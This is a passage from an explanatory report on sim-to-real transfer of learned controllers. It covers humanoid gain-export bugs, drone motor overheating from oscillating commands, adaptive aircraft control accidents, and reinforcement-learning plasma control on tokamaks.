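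After training, a program saves the network to a file with eleven settings, including the stiffness (K_p) and damping (K_d) of each joint, the starting pose and the length of the motion. The robot's onboard software reads these settings and applies them to the motors. Each joint's servo takes its target angle from the network and its gains, K_p and K_d, from the file, so the wrong gains will produce the wrong torques even if the network is good.

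Some exported controllers performed excellently in simulation but made the real robot tremble and fall. The file loaded normally and contained the right network, and no program reported an error. When Shehata exported the controller again, the robot was unstable in a different way.

Shehata traced the problem to domain randomization, which varied joint stiffness and other properties. The export took settings from the training environment, and under certain conditions it wrote randomly varied values to the file. The numbers were in the right format and place, but their values were wrong.

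If such a file made the left ankle 20% too stiff and the right ankle 20% too soft, the left would push 1.5 times as hard as the right for the same error in angle, and the robot might well veer to one side. But a network trained on variations of up to 20% should tolerate most combinations within that range, so the real errors may have been larger or may have added to existing mismatches. Shehata doesn't publish the wrong values or the number of bad files, so the severity of the corruption is unknown.

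Testing in the training simulator would not reveal this fault if the simulator uses its own gains instead of the file's. Shehata changed the export program to prevent the corruption, wrote a check that detects it from the file alone, and added a repair that takes seconds and does not change the network. A second check catches files with no settings. Shehata used checked files from the third version onwards and reports stable operation since then.

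*AGILE* had already warned of "silent bugs" in exporting controllers, such as joints listed in the wrong order, although Shehata believes that nobody had reported this class of failure before. *AGILE* recommended writing the necessary settings to a file automatically, which prevents errors from copying them by hand. But Shehata's robot fell because of an automatically written file, so the settings themselves also need checking against a trusted source.

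### High scores in simulation, falls on the floor

The rest of the dance project shows how little a simulated success rate can reveal about the real robot:

| Version | Simulated 10-second runs completed | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.3% | Fell early in at least three trials, after roughly ten seconds |
| 2 | 98.5% | Finished twice on a foam mat with someone steadying it |
| 3 | 97.6% | Danced unaided for 22 seconds on a hard floor |
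| 5 | 99.7% | Finished all three trials, but needed catching after the abrupt ending |
| 10 | 99.7% | Danced unaided for 9.7 minutes |

Version 1 never finished the whole dance routine on the robot. It would have finished about 93% of the time if each 10-second stretch had carried the same independent risk of failure as the simulated runs.

Shehata credits the improvement in version 3 to training with a constant error in the robot's estimate of its own position, which taught the network to rely less on that estimate. But version 3 was also the first to use checked files. A corrupted file may have contributed to the earlier failures, which would make the change in training look more effective than it was.

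The trial counts are small and don't always agree with the descriptions. In one table, version 3 fell during steps on one leg, while in another it had one partial completion and no falls. Performance clearly improved overall, from early falls to a dance of nearly ten minutes, but the figures aren't enough to estimate a failure rate for any single version.

Shehata reports that all versions reliably failed on foam. The training simulator had varied friction and bounce but always used a rigid floor. On a hard floor, version 10 only drifted slowly. It occasionally lost its balance and recovered at once, but ended up a few centimetres further back, and after 9.7 minutes it was about 1.5 metres behind where it had started. Such a drift matters little unless the robot is near the edge of a stage. The same controller had drifted less three months earlier. Shehata suspects that the calibration of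 the joints and motion sensor had changed, but hasn't confirmed this.

In the same project, the robot also collapsed slowly. To start the dance on stage, it has to switch from the manufacturer's walking controller to Shehata's software. The switch leaves the motors without torque for 45 to 140 milliseconds, and then the new software catches the robot and holds its pose. The robot gradually sank when the ankle stiffness was 80 newton-metres per radian, but stood when it was at least 150.

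A rough calculation explains the difference. A standing robot that leans by a small angle needs its ankles to push back harder than gravity pulls it over. For a mass of 35 kilograms with its centre 0.65 metres above the ankles (an assumed height), gravity's pull is

35 × 9.81 × 0.65 ≈ 223 newton-metres per radian.

Two ankles at 80 supply 160, which is too little, while two at 150 supply 300, which is enough. The threshold is sharp, at about 112 per ankle, but just below it the ankles still cancel most of gravity's pull, so the robot tips over slowly and leaves some time to respond. In a later attempt, the robot tipped forward by 20 degrees in about two seconds, and a tilt monitor stopped it.

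### Incidents in public

Two incidents in 2026 happened outside controlled trials. In February, a G1 reportedly thrashed after a fall and bloodied a man's nose. In August, robots reportedly thrashed or crashed at the World Robot Conference in Beijing.

Video of a thrashing robot can show how it moved and who got hurt, but not why it thrashed. Without the robot's logs or a technical account from its manufacturer, neither event is evidence of model mismatch.

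A robot could thrash after a fall even if its controller had been trained in a perfect simulator. Training for a controller that follows motions usually ends an attempt once the robot strays too far from its target, so the network gets little or no training on what to do when the robot is lying on the floor. Gao and colleagues began with a limit of 1.5 metres and tightened it to 0.3, and Shehata's training also stopped such attempts. If the network keeps running after a fall, it may send the legs towards positions meant for standing, with the ground or a bystander in the way. An operator's command, a faulty sensor or a routine for getting up could cause movements that look much the same on film. Telling these causes apart would require a record of which controller was active and the commands it sent to each joint.

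A robot already on the ground is normally safe once its joints are soft, so the remedy is fairly simple. The K1's software includes guards for tilt, falls, excessive joint speed and outdated sensor data, and a key that softens the joints at any time. Memmesheimer and Behnke say their G1 has no fall detection. Guards like the K1's would limit thrashing whatever its cause, as long as they run independently of the part that has failed. Keeping people out of reach would also help.

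### What the operator can see

A fall is the easiest of these failures to notice, but once a humanoid starts to topple, there is about a second or less to respond, so useful warnings have to come earlier. For the Bonn robot, tilt in simulation gave a warning before the real robot moved at all. On the K1, the warnings were visible shaking and logs of motor effort. During a forward lunge, at least one motor was at its torque limit in 8.1% of control steps with the original controller, compared with 1.1% with a nearly final retrained version.

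Heat and wear can build up for much longer, but the task score doesn't reflect them. A jumping G1 could land every jump successfully until an overheated motor disabled it. Preventing that failure requires a temperature sensor and a limit that stops the robot, even when it is doing what the operator asked.

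## What happened with quadrotors and aircraft

A humanoid can overheat its motors while still scoring well on its task. A racing drone had the same problem, and researchers measured how much harder the learned controller drove the drone's motors than a conventional controller did.

The drone was a quadrotor, which steers by speeding up some of its four propellers and slowing others.

### A drone that flew well and overheated

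Neuroflight, a project at Boston University led by William Koch, trained small neural networks in simulation to fly NF1, a custom-built racing quadrotor. The pilot's sticks set how fast the drone should rotate about each of its three axes. The network compares these target rates with the measured ones and directly sets the power of the four motors. Most such drones instead use a *PID controller*, which sums three corrections, one based on the current error, one on the accumulated error and one on how fast the error is changing.

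*How to Train your Quadrotor* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) reports that only one of the dozens of networks trained for Neuroflight was controllable on the real drone. Koch's team found it by trial and error in basic test flights. A second paper, *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020), puts the number of flight-worthy networks at "a handful". Neither count is exact, but by both accounts most of the networks failed on the real drone.

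The best network followed the pilot's commands about as well as a tuned PID controller, with an average error of 5.19 degrees per second against 5.01. But it drew 22.87 amperes on average, while the PID controller drew 8.07. Mysore and colleagues had to limit their test flights with this network because the motors overheated and might have failed.

The heat that a motor's windings produce grows with the square of the current. If the winding current rose in proportion to the measured current, the network heated the windings about

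(22.87 / 8.07)² ≈ 8

times as much as the PID controller did. This is only a rough estimate. The measured average is not the current inside each winding, and a fluctuating current produces more heat than a steady one with the same average. For example, a current that switches between 0 and 20 amperes averages 10 but heats a wire twice as much as a steady 10. The flights may also have differed, since the network's figure comes from what the paper calls a similar hover test.

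The extra current also shortened the flights. A 1.3 ampere-hour battery would last almost 10 minutes at 8.07 amperes but under three and a half minutes at 22.87. So hot motors and a battery that ran down quickly gave the pilot signs of trouble that did not appear in the tracking error.

### Why the tracking error looked normal

The network's motor commands oscillated most strongly at about 330 cycles per second. A later network on the same drone issued about 730 commands per second. If the earlier network ran at a similar rate, it was reversing direction with almost every command.

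The drone's body barely responds to such fast changes. Suppose the motors push it back and forth with a peak angular acceleration of 5,000 degrees per second squared. At a frequency f, its rotation rate then wobbles by

5,000 / (2πf) degrees per second.

The wobble would be 265 degrees per second at 3 cycles per second, which any pilot would notice, but at 330 cycles per second it is only 2.4 degrees per second and hardly affects the tracking error. The motors still use current to speed up the propellers in each cycle, and much of that energy ends up as heat.

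Mysore and colleagues found that such oscillations can develop even in a perfect simulator. They used several algorithms to train controllers on a trivial task, in which the controller is given its distance from a goal and moves by exactly the amount it commands. It should command one move covering the whole distance. Instead, the networks learned to command large moves in one direction or the other, almost like a switch, and kept jumping around the goal.

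Neuroflight's training score penalised abrupt commands, but it added this penalty to four other terms on very different scales. A jump of half the range in one motor's command lowered the score by 50 points. While the drone was close to its target rotation rate, reducing the average motor power by 5 percentage points raised the score by 50 points. The network could therefore offset the penalty for rough commands with points from other terms.

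The problem was already measurable in simulation. Mysore and colleagues split each motor signal into its frequencies and calculated

Sm = 2 / (n × f_s) × Σ (amplitude × frequency),

where n is the number of frequencies and f_s the number of samples per second. A higher score means rougher commands. In units of a thousandth, the Neuroflight network scored 3.23 in the simulator, compared with 0.29 for the PID controller. Its simulated tracking error, however, was 7.30 degrees per second against the PID controller's 11.41. An engineer who looked only at tracking would have chosen the network, while one who checked the commands would have seen that they were 11 times as rough.

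### What RE+AL changed

RE+AL, the replacement described in *How to Train your Quadrotor*, used the same improved simulator as Neuroflight but changed the training:

1. The score had three parts, each between 0 and 1: accurate tracking, small changes between successive motor commands, and motor power close to the 34% needed to hover.
2. The training algorithm combined them by multiplying all three and taking the cube root, instead of adding them.
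3. The network received its own previous command as an input, along with the drone's rotation rate and how that rate was changing.
4. The simulated pilot's commands varied continuously. In Neuroflight, they had jumped to one value, stayed there for a few seconds and returned to zero.
5. Training stopped after about a million steps, because longer training improved performance in simulation but often made it worse on the real drone.

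Multiplying the scores prevents good tracking from making up for rough commands. If tracking and power both score 1 and smoothness scores 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.7, but the cube root of the product is 0.46. If smoothness falls to zero, the average is still 0.67, but the cube root is zero.

Every network trained this way could fly the real drone. The average tracking error was 4.20 degrees per second and the average current was 5.86 amperes, both lower than the PID controller's. By the same calculation as before, the Neuroflight network produced about 15 times as much heat in the windings as these networks did. The strongest fast oscillation dropped to about 130 cycles per second and was much weaker. Training took less than 50 minutes instead of nearly nine hours.

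The RE+AL networks' advantage over the PID controller is less certain than their advantage over Neuroflight. Their current draw varied by about ±3.1 amperes between networks, so some probably drew more than the PID controller. Some networks also made the drone suddenly roll or pitch when the pilot asked for a large change in yaw (rotation about the vertical axis). The pilot recovered quickly and did not consider this a major problem.

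Mysore and colleagues also tested the simulator by replaying motor commands from 160 half-second pieces of real flight. After 3 milliseconds, about two commands, the simulated rotation rate differed from the real one by 3 degrees per second on average, and the gap then grew much larger. They argue that the network only needs the simulator to be accurate two commands ahead. That standard seems too lenient, since a feedback loop can build up an oscillation over many commands. But the simulator can't be the only reason for Neuroflight's failures, because RE+AL's networks were trained in the same simulator.

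### Smoother commands since 2020

In their second paper, Mysore and colleagues built smoothness directly into the training algorithm instead of the score. Their method, CAPS, penalises the network in two ways: if its command differs from the next one, and if it would respond very differently to a slightly different sensor reading. The drone's results show what each penalty contributes:

| Controller | Error in simulation (°/s) | Error in flight (°/s) | Average current in flight |
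|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 11.41 | 5.01 | 8.07 A |
| Best Neuroflight network | 7.30 | 5.19 | 22.87 A |
| RE+AL, average | 6.75 | 4.20 | 5.86 A |
| CAPS, average | 9.26 | 9.28 | 4.86 A |
| Penalty on successive commands only | 11.36 | 7.82 | 7.59 A |
| Penalty on similar readings only | 16.66 | 14.85 | 4.59 A |

CAPS cut the current by nearly 80% compared with Neuroflight, but its tracking error was almost twice as large, which Mysore and colleagues considered acceptable for real flight. All the CAPS networks could also fly, although their training used a much simpler score than Neuroflight's. Two different methods of discouraging rough commands fixed the transfer problem, so rough commands were probably a main cause of it.

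Filtering a trained network's output can cause failure, even though it might seem a simpler repair. The filter delays each command, so the drone responds differently than it did when the network trained without one. When Mysore and colleagues added filters to a network that had learned their trivial task, most caused only small overshoots, but one made the working controller fail abruptly, with a complete loss of control.

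Tests on a real drone support this warning. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy for Quadrotor Control?*, compared seven ways of getting smooth commands on the Crazyflie, a hand-sized quadrotor, as it flew figures of eight at three speeds. With a penalty on changes between successive commands, its average distance from the intended path was 1.6 centimetres at the slowest speed and 5.1 at the fastest. The drone failed at every speed when it used a filter instead. Some fast flights also failed when the penalty was too weak, and the drone was less agile and less accurate when it was too strong.

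By 2025, researchers treated oscillating commands as a known hazard. Yu and Lee (2025), in *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Quadrotor Low-Level Control*, warn that such commands can overheat motors and cause mechanical failure. Their method adds penalties like those in CAPS, plus one on command size. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also cautions against jerky flight because jerky motions that work in simulation transfer poorly to quadrotors with different weight, motors or drag.

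Measurement has also improved. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) limits the change between successive commands and reports both the average change and the frequency score Sm, which detects small, fast oscillations that the average can miss.

The latest methods try to suppress oscillation without making the controller sluggish. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, train the network to predict its next command from the previous state, and penalise it when the actual command differs from the prediction. They also penalise

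next command − 2 × current command + previous command.

This is zero for a steady increase such as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, but −0.4 for a reversal such as 0.4, 0.6, 0.4. A penalty on the size of each change would treat both sequences alike. Adding only the prediction part to an existing controller for a simulated hopping robot reduced the controller's roughness from 0.857 to 0.712, with no loss of performance. All the tests were in simulation, where Neuroflight's tracking had also looked good, so whether the method protects real motors is still unknown.

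Neural controllers are also getting easier to install. In *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers*, Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues (2025) added one to PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, and found similar tracking in simulation and real flight. If more people fly such networks, more will need to check motor current as well as tracking.

### Thirty percent too heavy

Chen and colleagues also ran one of the few hardware tests that show how performance changes with a known mismatch. They measured four properties of the Crazyflie, deliberately set one of them 30% too high in the simulator, trained a network there and flew it on the real drone:

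| Property set 30% too high | Average error on the real drone |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8 cm |
| Motor response time | 3.6 cm |
| Resistance to rotation | 4.1 cm |
| Thrust at a given propeller speed | 10.7 cm |
| Mass | Flight failed |

The first three errors degraded performance gracefully, although the thrust error nearly quadrupled the distance from the path. The mass error apparently ended the flights, since the paper gives an infinity sign instead of a distance. One controller design can therefore degrade gracefully under some mismatches and fail under another of the same size. The test used only one wrong value for each property, so it doesn't show how suddenly performance drops as the mass error grows.

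It is unclear why only the mass error was fatal. A network that learned to hover with a simulated drone 30% too heavy will initially accelerate the real one upwards at about 0.3 g. If the network overestimates thrust by 30%, the real drone will initially accelerate downwards at a similar rate, about 0.23 g. Part of the explanation may be that Chen and colleagues measured only horizontal error, so flying at the wrong height would not have worsened a drone's score.

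Domain randomization did not fix the network trained with the wrong mass. Chen and colleagues varied the mass by 30% either way around the wrong value, which should have brought the real mass at least to the edge of the training range, but the flight still failed. Randomizing around the wrong thrust value in the same way reduced the error from 10.7 to 3.5 centimetres. When the mass was already correct, varying it by 30% raised the error from 2.8 to 6.6 centimetres. Mass is easy to measure, so measuring it accurately would do more good than randomizing it in training.

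This study also shows how averages can leave out crashes. An earlier learned controller, DATT, had an average error of 11.4 centimetres on zigzag paths, counting only successful flights. Chen and colleagues are inconsistent about its 10 attempts, writing both that 4 failed and that 4 succeeded, so the failure rate was either 40% or 60%.

They chose the network for their own flights at random from three training runs, which makes their result more representative than those of earlier teams that picked the best. *Sim-to-(Multi)-Real* (2019), for instance, took the two networks with the smallest simulated errors and then chose the one that looked smoother.

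A controller can also keep a good position score while other parts of its performance get worse. Of Yu and Lee's four controllers, the one that followed its path best in real flight was on average 7.5 centimetres off in simulation and 8.4 in real flight. But its error in rotation rate rose from 7 to 13 degrees per second, the largest of the four, and its peak turning effort about the vertical axis was nearly seven times as high as in simulation.

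In *Low Level Control of a Quadrotor with Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Drew and colleagues (2019) trained a controller on three minutes of real flight data instead of in a simulator. Its task was to keep a Crazyflie quadrotor level and limit its rotation, without any measurement of the drone's position. The drone hovered for up to 6 seconds before it drifted too far. It could stay almost perfectly level while sliding sideways across the room.

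### How Swift lost its races

Swift, a learned racing controller from the University of Zurich, beat three champion drone pilots using only an onboard camera and motion sensors. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues describe it in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023). They trained Swift in simulation, then corrected the simulator with data from real flights.

Swift won 15 of 25 head-to-head races. Of its 10 losses, 4 followed a collision with the opponent and 4 followed a collision with a gate. In the other 2, it flew more slowly than the human. So 8 of the 10 losses were abrupt, and Swift crashed in at least 8 of the 25 races (32%).

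These crashes are weak evidence of how often a learned controller would crash in ordinary flight, because racing rewards flying as close as possible to the gates and to the drone's limits, and human pilots crash too. Not every crash is evidence of a flaw in the simulated physics, either. Swift's network received information about the drone's motion and the next gate but none about the opponent, so it could not have learned to avoid an opponent even if the simulator had modeled the drone perfectly.

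Swift's network set only the total thrust and rotation rates, and a conventional controller, which Yu and Lee describe as a PID controller, worked out the motor commands. This leaves the fastest part of the control loop to a well-understood controller, but the drone can still collide with something if the network chooses the wrong path. Swift wasn't trained to continue after a crash, whereas a human pilot could carry on if the drone still worked.

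### Adaptive controllers in crewed aircraft

Two older aircraft programmes are often cited as warnings about self-adjusting controllers. Their controllers adapted during flight and were not trained in simulation, so the programmes are relevant mainly to networks that keep learning after deployment.

The X-15 was a rocket plane that flew to the edge of space, where thin air makes control surfaces almost useless. One of the three X-15s had the MH-96, a Honeywell control system that adjusted its own gain. It raised the gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, then held it near that point. This kept the response strong in thin air but left the control loop close to its stability limit.

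On 15 November 1967, an X-15 drifted off its heading after an electrical disturbance near the top of its climb, at over 260,000 feet. It then went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin but was then in a steep dive. The control surfaces became much more effective in the denser air, so the control system's gain should have dropped. It stayed high, and the system drove the aircraft into a growing pitching oscillation. The X-15 broke up, and Adams was killed.

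The accident had several causes, including the electrical fault and probably Adams's misreading of an instrument. The control system removed the last chance of recovery, though it did not start the chain of events. This was the aircraft's 65th flight, but its earlier successes gave little indication of how the control system would behave in a hypersonic dive.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, re-examined the crash using adaptive control theory developed since then. The MH-96 had no stability proof, and their simulations suggest that a more modern adaptive controller would have performed better. This is only partly reassuring, because Rohrs and colleagues had already shown that even adaptive controllers with stability proofs can fail when the model leaves out fast dynamics.

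In NASA's later experiments with a modified F-15 in the 2000s, a neural network adjusted the aircraft's conventional controller during flight. The aim was to keep a damaged aircraft flyable, and engineers simulated damage by freezing one of the horizontal tail surfaces. A limiter restricted how far and how fast the network's contribution could change, and disconnected the network if its output was excessive.

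Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System Project*, found that the network generally improved the response in pitch, but in roll the pilot and the aircraft tended to fall into an oscillation, each correcting too late for the other. The limiter could contain extreme commands from the network, but commands that were each within the limits could still produce an oscillation.

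### Learned pilots on the X-62A

Simulation-trained controllers have come closest to a full-size test in a crewed jet on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out new flight software. Learned controllers first flew it in December 2022, in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. By September 2023, they had flown mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, closing to within 2,000 feet at up to 1,200 miles per hour.

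The X-62A can imitate other aircraft, so it already had automatic limits that return control to the people on board when a test goes too far. Two safety pilots could also take over from the network. This is run time assurance, with the learned controller as the complex system and the pilots as part of the fallback.

DARPA announced in April 2024 that the safety pilots had not needed to take over during the dogfights. Over 21 test flights, the programme had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The scale of the changes suggests that the first version needed a good deal of correction, although the total doesn't separate repairs from planned additions. The announcement didn't include who won the dogfights or how often the automatic limits were triggered.

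Twenty-one flights without a reported accident are encouraging but too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if all 21 had been independent tests of the same controller, the true rate could be as high as about 13% per flight at 95% confidence. The software also changed between flights, so the record is better evidence for the combination of limits, pilots and rapid correction than for any one network.

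## What happened with fusion machines, boats and process plants

Like the X-62A's test flights, fusion experiments surround learned controllers with conventional systems. But no person could take over a fusion experiment in time, because it lasts a few seconds and the plasma can escape within milliseconds.

A *tokamak* is a ring-shaped vessel that uses magnetic coils to hold a plasma away from its walls. The plasma is a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from its atoms, and it carries a large electric current around the ring. In a *disruption*, the machine suddenly loses the plasma, whose heat and current then pass into the surrounding structure. Research machines are built to survive many disruptions, but Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) warn in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* that even a few could permanently damage the inner wall of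 ITER, the large international tokamak under construction.

### Thirty-three commands

Physicists stretch the plasma vertically because a tall plasma holds its heat better. A tall plasma is also unstable. Once it drifts up or down, the magnetic field pushes it further the same way. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, controlled a plasma with a growth rate of about 1,400 per second on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. Without correction, a drift z₀ would become

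z₀ × e^(1400t)

after t seconds, so 1 millimetre would reach 10 centimetres in about 3.3 milliseconds. The network sent 10,000 commands a second to each of 19 coils, which gave it about 33 commands in that time. A toppling humanoid is hundreds of times slower.

The vertical instability depends on the plasma's shape. When the network's only task was to hold the plasma's position and current, it made the plasma shorter without being instructed to, and this removed the instability. A controller can move the plant into a condition that needs less control where the task allows it.

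Degrave and colleagues had anticipated many errors in their simulator. They modelled the sensors' delay and noise, and the power supplies' delay and voltage offset. Between simulated runs, they varied the plasma's pressure, electrical resistance and current profile within ranges taken from earlier experiments. They also knew that a power supply could get stuck at zero when the current in a coil changed direction, so they penalised currents near zero, and the network learned to raise the voltage and cross zero quickly. During training, they ended a run with a penalty if it reached conditions where they knew the simulator was poor.

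In a one-second test on TCV, the network changed the plasma's current, height and shape and then prepared it for shutdown. The typical shape error was 0.75 centimetres, within the team's target of 2 centimetres. Some quantities kept a small steady error. The main text describes successful discharges (a *discharge*, or shot, is one run of the machine) and gives no failure rate.

### More accurate, then lost

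The follow-up study includes a failure. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, trained more accurate controllers for TCV, partly by scoring shape errors more strictly. On a simple task, holding one shape for a second, the results were:

| Controller | Shape error in simulation | Shape error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier controller | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
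| Updated training | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Updated training with a stricter score | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |

The stricter score halved the error in simulation but increased it by about a quarter on the real machine. This is a measured case of the performance flip that Maghsoumi and Fallah described in racing, though each controller was tested in only one discharge. Tracey and colleagues suspect that the plasma's electrical resistance was near the edge of the training range. The error started small and grew during the discharge, but the plasma stayed under control.

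A harder task ended in a disruption. An *X-point* is where the magnetic field that shapes the plasma cancels out and field lines cross, and the plasma's exhaust leaves along those lines. A *snowflake* is a plasma shape with two X-points close together, to spread the exhaust over more of the wall. The network brought the X-points from 34 centimetres apart to the intended 6.7, but the plasma oscillated up and down more and more widely, and its boundary jumped back and forth between the two X-points. The plasma disrupted 0.58 seconds after the network took over.

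The average X-point error in this discharge was 1.74 centimetres, less than half the 3.66 centimetres of the equivalent 2022 experiment. The average covers only the time when the network had control, so losing the plasma did not worsen it. Ranking the two controllers by this error would therefore favour the one that disrupted. The growing oscillations might have given a monitor some warning, but the paper doesn't report how long they lasted. This was the only one of the paper's four new discharges that ended early.

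### Higher pressure at DIII-D

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) brought this kind of control to DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. Most of them work for Next Step Fusion, a private company. Their tests went like this:

1. The usual controllers created the plasma and ran another team's experiment.
2. Late in the discharge, the network took over the 18 coils that shape the plasma.
3. Every 250 microseconds, it read the raw magnetic sensors and coil currents and sent a new command to each coil's power electronics.
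4. A conventional stabiliser, running 20,000 times a second, could continue to correct the plasma's vertical position.

Using the end of a discharge meant that a failed test would not spoil the other team's work.

The first controllers, from 2024, were trained mostly on low-pressure plasmas. Their simulated runs began with a hot or cold plasma but included no extra heating, so the plasma cooled during each run. Subbotin and colleagues tested them at different values of β_N, a scaled ratio of the plasma's pressure to the magnetic pressure. Below about 0.5 to 0.7, the errors in the plasma's shape and centre stayed under 2 centimetres. At higher values, the errors grew steadily. This is one of the few tests on real hardware to show how performance changes with a measured mismatch between training and operating conditions.

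In one discharge with more heating than the controller's reference case, the plasma's outer edge moved much closer to the wall. The centre stayed on target, so an operator watching only the centre would have missed this. The higher pressure made the plasma swell, and the network's coil currents were 15% lower in total, which let it swell further.

Later in the same discharge, the team switched off the vertical stabiliser that had been backing up the network, and control stayed as good as before until the discharge ended. The network also kept control for three seconds, although its simulated runs had lasted at most one. The paper doesn't give this plasma's growth rate, so it's unclear how much the stabiliser had been helping.

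Another of the first controllers had trained on plasmas in the ordinary state, with only short bursts of 2 megawatts of heating. The team ran it on a plasma in *H-mode*, a state that holds heat much better, with 7.5 megawatts of continuous heating. The controller failed gracefully: the plasma strayed further from its targets but came back when the heating stopped.

For the 2025 controllers, Subbotin and colleagues changed the simulation so that each run kept the plasma's temperature and density profiles constant, at a level that varied widely from run to run. This meant the network was also trained to control a hot plasma. On DIII-D, these controllers kept the shape within about 1.5 centimetres and the centre within 1 centimetre. Changes in heating and injections of frozen fuel pellets had no visible effect on the plasma's position. Over 11 discharges, the vertical position of the X-point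 was still typically about 4 centimetres off, ten times the horizontal error, because the training had not covered how current is distributed near the plasma's edge.

These statistics come from the last 100 milliseconds of each test, to exclude transient effects. They describe how well the network held a settled plasma, not how smoothly it took over. The paper reports no disruption caused by a network.

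### Treating the unfamiliar as a fault

Subbotin and colleagues conclude that the range of simulated plasmas defines where the controller should work with known accuracy. A future power plant, which will run in only a few conditions, could therefore treat everything outside that range as a fault and trigger its machine protection, deliberately stopping before performance could decline to the point of failure.

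This is sensible for a reactor that costs billions, but it requires a monitor that can detect when the plasma has left the range. Temperatures and other properties partly define that range, and according to the paper they are rarely available in real time. The rule would also have stopped the H-mode test, in which the network kept control outside its training range. A power plant might accept such false alarms if stopping were safe and cheap, but in a tokamak it often isn't.

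An alarm also helps only if the controller can still respond. Seo and colleagues trained a network to avoid *tearing instability*, in which the magnetic surfaces that hold the plasma break up. This instability is the leading cause of disruptions. The network set the total heating power and one aspect of the plasma's shape, and conventional controllers worked out the coil currents. Training rewarded the network for high pressure and penalized it when the tearing risk predicted by a forecasting model exceeded a threshold. The team trained controllers with three different thresholds and reported one discharge for each on DIII-D.

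The controllers with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 kept the plasma stable to the planned end of the high-power phase. The most cautious controller, with a threshold of 0.2, failed. It kept the risk very low for most of the discharge, but a large instability appeared at 5.5 seconds. The forecasting model predicted the instability 300 milliseconds ahead, and the network commanded less heating, but the heating was already at the minimum the team had set to keep the plasma in H-mode. The team had not included that minimum in training.

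The warning came 300 milliseconds ahead, which is long for a tokamak, but it didn't help because the network had learned to rely on an action that the real machine would not carry out. Its cautious control made this worse by continually lowering the heating to the limit. Each threshold was tested with only one discharge, so bad luck may partly explain the failure, but the limit missing from the simulator is a specific error that engineers can correct.

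### How to end a discharge

Like a walking biped, a tokamak needs a working controller to reach a safe state, because cutting the power does not make it safe at once. Its operators have to bring down the plasma's current and energy in a controlled *ramp-down*, which usually takes the plasma closer to several kinds of instability. In a recent record-setting campaign at JET, a large European tokamak, most disruptions happened during the ramp-down. For one type of discharge, raising the current by about 15% increased the share that disrupted from about 20% to 50%.

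The harm a disruption does depends on the current and energy left in the plasma when it ends. Wang, So and colleagues (2024), in *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs*, note that an unmitigated disruption could stop a planned pilot plant such as ARC for months or longer, while one at low enough energy has no real consequences. They trained a network in simulation to bring the plasma down safely. They don't recommend giving it live control of a new reactor without extensive testing, and instead suggest using it beforehand to write a library of fixed schedules that engineers can check one by one.

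A team with some of the same members tried this on TCV. In Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, no network ran during the discharge. The researchers trained a model of the plasma on 311 past ramp-downs, only a handful of them near the high-performance conditions they wanted. Reinforcement learning then used the model to find a schedule for current, heating and shape, and the team programmed this schedule into the machine. The goal was to reach 40 kiloamperes and 0.5 kilojoules without disrupting. In order, the discharges went like this:

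| Discharges | Schedule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Existing ramp-down, for comparison | Disrupted at about 80 kA and 4 kJ |
| 1 | First learned schedule | Reached the goal, then disrupted |
| 2 | Tests to fix an old software fault | Used for debugging |
| 1 | Learned schedule with the fault fixed | Lost vertically |
| 1 | Retrained to allow for position errors | Ended at low current and energy |
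| 4 | Retrained again, two at 20% higher current | All ended below 40 kA |

The vertical loss came from a small error that the training had left out. The real gap between the plasma and the inner wall differed slightly from the scheduled gap, which increased the growth rate of the vertical instability roughly tenfold. Wang and colleagues then added random gap errors to the training. A later discharge had similar gap errors, but its stability hardly changed.

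With no gap error, the schedule that failed was more stable than the one made with domain randomization. Domain randomization therefore reduced stability slightly at the planned gap but increased it much more at other gaps. But the team learned which error to randomize from a run in which it lost the plasma.

The results also depend on how one measures failure. The plasma disrupted under the first learned schedule, but only after reaching the goal, so the schedule succeeded when judged by current and energy. This is a reasonable way to judge harm, because disruptions that a simple count treats alike can release different amounts of energy. The magnetic energy is proportional to the square of the current, so a disruption at 40 kiloamperes releases about a quarter as much of it as one at 80.

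Compared with five earlier high-performance discharges, the improvement in stored energy was statistically significant whether or not the two debugging discharges were included. The improvement in current was significant only when they were excluded. Wang and colleagues urge caution because the samples are small. In one of the last four discharges, the plasma came down safely even though some of the heating failed and a tearing instability was already present, neither of which was in the model.

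### A boat that turns too far

A controller failure is much less serious on a boat in calm water. If the motors stop, the boat floats and drifts, which is close to a safe state unless rocks or swimmers are nearby. Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, trained a controller for a 36-kilogram catamaran that catches floating waste. The boat becomes heavier and harder to steer as its net fills. It has no rudder and turns by running its two thrusters at different power.

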